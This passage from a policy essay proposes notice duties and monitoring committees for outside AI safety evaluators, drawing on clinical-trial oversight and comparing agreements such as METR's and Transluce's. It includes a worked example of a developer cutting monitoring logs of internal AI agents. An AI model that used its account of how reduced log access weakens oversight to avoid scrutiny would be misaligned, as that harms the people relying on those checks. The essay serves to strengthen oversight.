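A developer could also use the rule to get rid of criticism. If it disliked a finding about weak monitoring, it could change the monitoring slightly and announce that the finding no longer applied. A favourable finding should therefore be marked "under review" as soon as one of its conditions fails, but an unfavourable one should stand until the evaluator confirms that the developer has fixed the problem.

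Reviewing the change might take only a few days. If the evaluator had not finished within, say, 20 business days, it would withdraw the finding until the review was complete. This deadline would limit how long a doubtful finding could stay in use, without penalising every small improvement.

### What clinical-trial committees do

Someone has to receive notices, decide whether they are adequate, and spot when one is missing. Data monitoring committees do a comparable job in many large clinical trials. Their members, usually doctors and statisticians from outside the trial, review the results while patients are still receiving treatment. The company running the trial normally does not see how the treatments compare until the end, so that early results cannot influence how it conducts the study.

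In 2006 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that each committee work under a written charter. The charter sets out the schedule and format of meetings, the format of interim reports, who may see those reports and how members handle conflicts of interest. How often a committee meets depends on how fast patients join, how quickly medical events build up and how risky the treatment is. A committee can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, but the company usually makes the decision.

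The committee's charter is the feature AI developers could copy most easily. When its members and the company agree in advance that a report with specified tables is due every three months, everyone can see when a report is late or a table is missing.

These committees can also correct a misleading public claim. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's committee, which had seen later data, told the company and government health officials that the figure might rely on outdated information. A federal research institute made the concern public within about a day, and AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76% later that week. The difference was small. The committee was able to raise the problem because it had newer results to compare with the announcement and a public body to tell, and few AI evaluators have both.

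### What a monitoring committee would do between audits

A monitoring committee at an AI developer would start with a list of everything the company had promised to provide, such as reports, logs, model access and staff interviews, and when each item was due. It would meet every month to check the list, or about once per launch at Anthropic's recent pace. Most of this is clerical work that a small staff could do.

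The members would deal with the exceptions. They would hear disputes about access and redactions, decide whether a finding needed review, and ask for an examination when a change was too large to wait for the next audit. They would also need to be able to meet within a day or two of an emergency cut in access. Each quarter, they could publish a list of late reports and cuts in access, leaving out anything confidential.

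The committee should also have to approve ending an evaluator's contract. At listed American companies, the board's audit committee, rather than the managers whose accounts are being audited, hires and oversees the auditor. The same rule at an AI developer would make it harder for a manager to drop an evaluator over a critical report.

#### Bodies that could take this on

| Body | Published powers | Published meeting frequency | Main weakness |
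|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Can delay a model's release; hears disputes with Transluce and receives its unredacted findings | None found | Its members help run a foundation with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects some directors; can request an outside review of a Risk Report; receives notice of some major corporate actions | None found | Large enough majorities of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent |
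| Scientific panel under the EU's AI Act | Can alert the AI Office to a risk; can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer | None set in the Act | Advises on many developers and cannot give them orders |

OpenAI's committee has the strongest direct power because it can hold up a release. It also has a formal connection to at least one evaluator, Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that disagreements about access or redactions go first to a contact at the company, and can then go to executives and the committee. Transluce may also take a concern straight to the committee.

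The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which is a good reason to give them the job. Anthropic said in 2023 that the Trust would receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. An evaluator losing access to a log would probably not qualify, so Anthropic would have to extend the notice to cover such changes.

The European panel is the most independent of the three, and the Commission can fine a developer that ignores a formal request for information. But the panel was not set up to check each month whether one company's logs had arrived. It would be sensible for the company's own committee to receive the register and for the regulator to receive a copy of serious notices, so that no committee could ignore them unnoticed. In the United States, no federal body has a comparable role for frontier models, so the copy might have to go to a state agency.

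### What current agreements provide

Evaluators have been asking for better terms since the autumn. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter of 18 September, would put a time limit on redactions and allow them only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. It also asks for prompt, unfiltered contact with boards, protection from retaliation and funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. Evaluators would benefit from these terms. NPR describes the Forum as an industry group, and its chair works for Transluce.

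METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA. METR also wrote that month that independent experiments would ideally come with the kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have, Mother Jones reported. An evaluator with that access could also tell more easily when the company had cut it.

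In the table, "none found" means that the public accounts of an agreement mention no such term. The private contracts may contain one.

| Agreement or proposal | Notice when access changes | Redaction | Early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | None in the provisions that Bak-Coleman quotes | None in those provisions | None in those provisions |
| METR's October proposal | Openness about limits on access; no notice period found | Openness about redactions | None found |
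| METR's joint assessment of four companies, early 2026 | None found | Companies could remove any non-public information about themselves | Any company could withdraw at any time, for any reason |
| METR at Anthropic | None found | Narrowly defined; METR may dispute redactions in public | None found |
| Apollo at OpenAI | None found; Apollo may list questions it could not assess | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | None found for the four-month stay |
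| Transluce at OpenAI | None found; Transluce will publish its requests for more access and OpenAI's answers | Intellectual property and other non-public information | None found for the six-week stay |

AEF-1 is useful here mainly as a form for disclosing evaluators' working conditions, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its stay at OpenAI. The passages Bak-Coleman quotes require that the developer not control the evaluator and that the evaluator disclose possible conflicts of interest. He argues that the standard cannot stop evaluators from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. A notice period would not remove that incentive either, but a guaranteed final report would at least let an evaluator whose contract was not renewed explain what happened during it.

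Transluce's promise to publish its requests and OpenAI's answers comes closest to a notice of change. If Transluce asks for a set of test results and OpenAI refuses, readers will learn about the refusal and how it affected the conclusions only in the final report, weeks later. Transluce's terms also do not specify what happens if OpenAI withdraws access it has already granted.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* groups the company's protocols under six headings, including scoping, dispute resolution and publication periods. No heading is specifically about reduced access or early termination, though the protocol on "scoping and iteration" would be a natural place for both.

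The joint assessment shows why termination terms matter. Any of the four companies could have left partway through, and one that expected an unflattering result would have had more reason to leave. METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the report omits some interesting supporting details without a note. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication, for notice rather than approval. It would be fair for companies to give evaluators at least a week's notice before changing access or reporting.

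### A worked example: weekly logs become quarterly summaries

Suppose a developer sends an evaluator weekly logs from the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The logs show each alert, the agent's written reasoning and how staff responded. The evaluator has a 20% chance of noticing a given problem in each week's logs. By the delay formula, the evaluator finds a new problem after 4.5 weeks on average.

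The developer now wants to replace the logs with a summary every 13 weeks. If each summary also gave the evaluator a 20% chance of noticing a problem, the average delay would rise to 58.5 weeks. The chance might well be higher, because a summary covers more time than a week's logs. But even if every summary revealed every problem, the average delay would be 6.5 weeks plus the time the developer takes to write the summary, which is still longer than with weekly logs.

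A good notice could be quite short:

> 5 April 2027
>
> From 3 May, we will replace the weekly logs we send you from the monitoring of our internal AI agents with a summary every three months. The first will cover 3 May to 31 July and reach you by 13 August. Preparing the logs takes two engineers about a day each per week, and we need their time for other work. Our head of security approved the change on 31 March. It does not follow a security incident. The summaries will give the number of alerts at each level of severity and the median time staff took to respond, but will leave out individual alerts and the agents' reasoning. We will keep the full logs for two years, and you may read any week's logs at our office on two business days' notice. Your February report found that staff reviewed every serious alert within 48 hours. That finding relied on the logs, and the summaries will not be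 enough to confirm it after 3 May. Please send your comments to us and to the monitoring committee by 19 April. We will publish this notice and your reply on 26 April.

The sentence about the 48-hour finding is the most useful. The median response time could be six hours even if nobody looked at a few serious alerts for a month, and without that sentence, readers of the February report would not know that the evaluator could no longer check.

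#### Without an emergency

The evaluator has two weeks to reply and four more weeks of logs. It could ask the developer to write a trial summary of the previous quarter, then compare that summary with the logs it already has. If ten problems appeared in the logs but only two in the summary, the committee would have good evidence that the summaries were inadequate.

The committee could then suggest keeping the logs but exporting them automatically, which might reduce the stated two days of work a week to almost nothing. If the developer refused, the committee would know that the workload was probably not the only reason.

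Suppose the developer goes ahead anyway. The evaluator marks its 48-hour finding as under review from 3 May. It can still visit the office to read a sample of weeks, chosen at short notice, and that may be enough to confirm the finding. If the developer also ended the office visits, the evaluator would withdraw the finding and say in its next report that it could not reach a conclusion about how staff handle alerts.

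Without a notice, the evaluator would realise within about a week that the logs had stopped, but its contract might forbid it to tell anyone. The committee would find out at its next monthly check. The public would go on reading the February report until the first summary arrived in August, 102 days after the logs ended.

#### With an emergency

Now suppose the developer discovers on 5 April that a thief has the password to the server from which the evaluator downloads the logs. The developer should cut the connection immediately and, the same day, tell the evaluator and the committee that it is down for security reasons, without describing the weakness. Within three business days, it should give them a written explanation and an expected date for restoring access.

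The monitoring system keeps recording, and the developer preserves the logs. The suspension ends after ten business days, on 19 April, unless the committee agrees to extend it. The evaluator then receives the two weeks of logs it missed, so the emergency delays discovery of any problem by about two weeks at most. The developer tells the public once the server is safe, or after 30 days if the repair takes longer.

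If the developer decided during the emergency that it preferred quarterly summaries, it would still have to send the ordinary notice and wait 20 business days. The stolen password is a good reason to close a server for two weeks, but not to stop the evaluator from reading the logs in a locked room at the office.

### Objections to a duty of notice

#### Trade secrets

Companies may worry that notices will reveal their plans. CNA reported that the information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes over redactions. But a notice usually needs much less detail than a risk assessment. The developer in the example can announce that its logs are ending without disclosing what they contain.

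If a developer announced that evaluators could no longer test an unreleased model, competitors would learn that the model existed. If the developer needs to keep that secret, the public notice could refer only to "an internal system", while the evaluator and the committee, who have signed confidentiality agreements, would receive the full version. The developer would publish the rest once the reason for secrecy had passed, in line with the time limits that the AI Evaluator Forum wants for redactions.

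#### Urgent cuts

A company that discovers an intruder cannot wait for a committee to meet, so in the example it acts first and reports the same day. The greater danger is that developers will routinely cite security to justify cuts that have nothing to do with it. The automatic end date makes this harder, and the committee can count how often a developer declares an emergency. One emergency a year is probably genuine, but a developer that declares six, all shortly after critical reports, should explain the pattern.

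Preserving the evidence matters more than giving notice quickly. If a developer deletes two weeks of logs during an emergency, restoring evaluators' access will not recover them. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice already have to keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

#### Too many notices

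Developers change their systems constantly, and an evaluator who received notice of every change would soon stop reading the notices. Suppose a developer makes ten changes a week, and 12 of the year's 520 changes reduce access or break a validity condition. At two hours per change, an evaluator would need 1,040 hours to study all of them, about half a year's work for one person, but only 24 hours to study the 12 important ones.

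The developer could automatically record all 520 changes in a log that evaluators can search, and send notices only for the 12 that matter. The developer would still decide which those were, but the evaluator could check a random sample of the log for changes that should have prompted a notice. It would also help if findings stated precisely the conditions under which they hold, because it would then be clear whether a change breaks one of those conditions.

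#### Discouraging access in the first place

A duty to give notice of reduced access could embarrass developers that share their logs and later stop, while those that never shared them would have nothing to report. A developer might respond by offering less access from the start.

Time limits would reduce this problem. A developer could grant access to its logs for 12 months and publish the end date at the start. Evaluators would then have a year's warning if the developer did not renew, and it would need to send a special notice only if it ended access early. The committee could also publish a yearly comparison of what each developer lets outsiders see, with any company that shared nothing at the bottom of the list.
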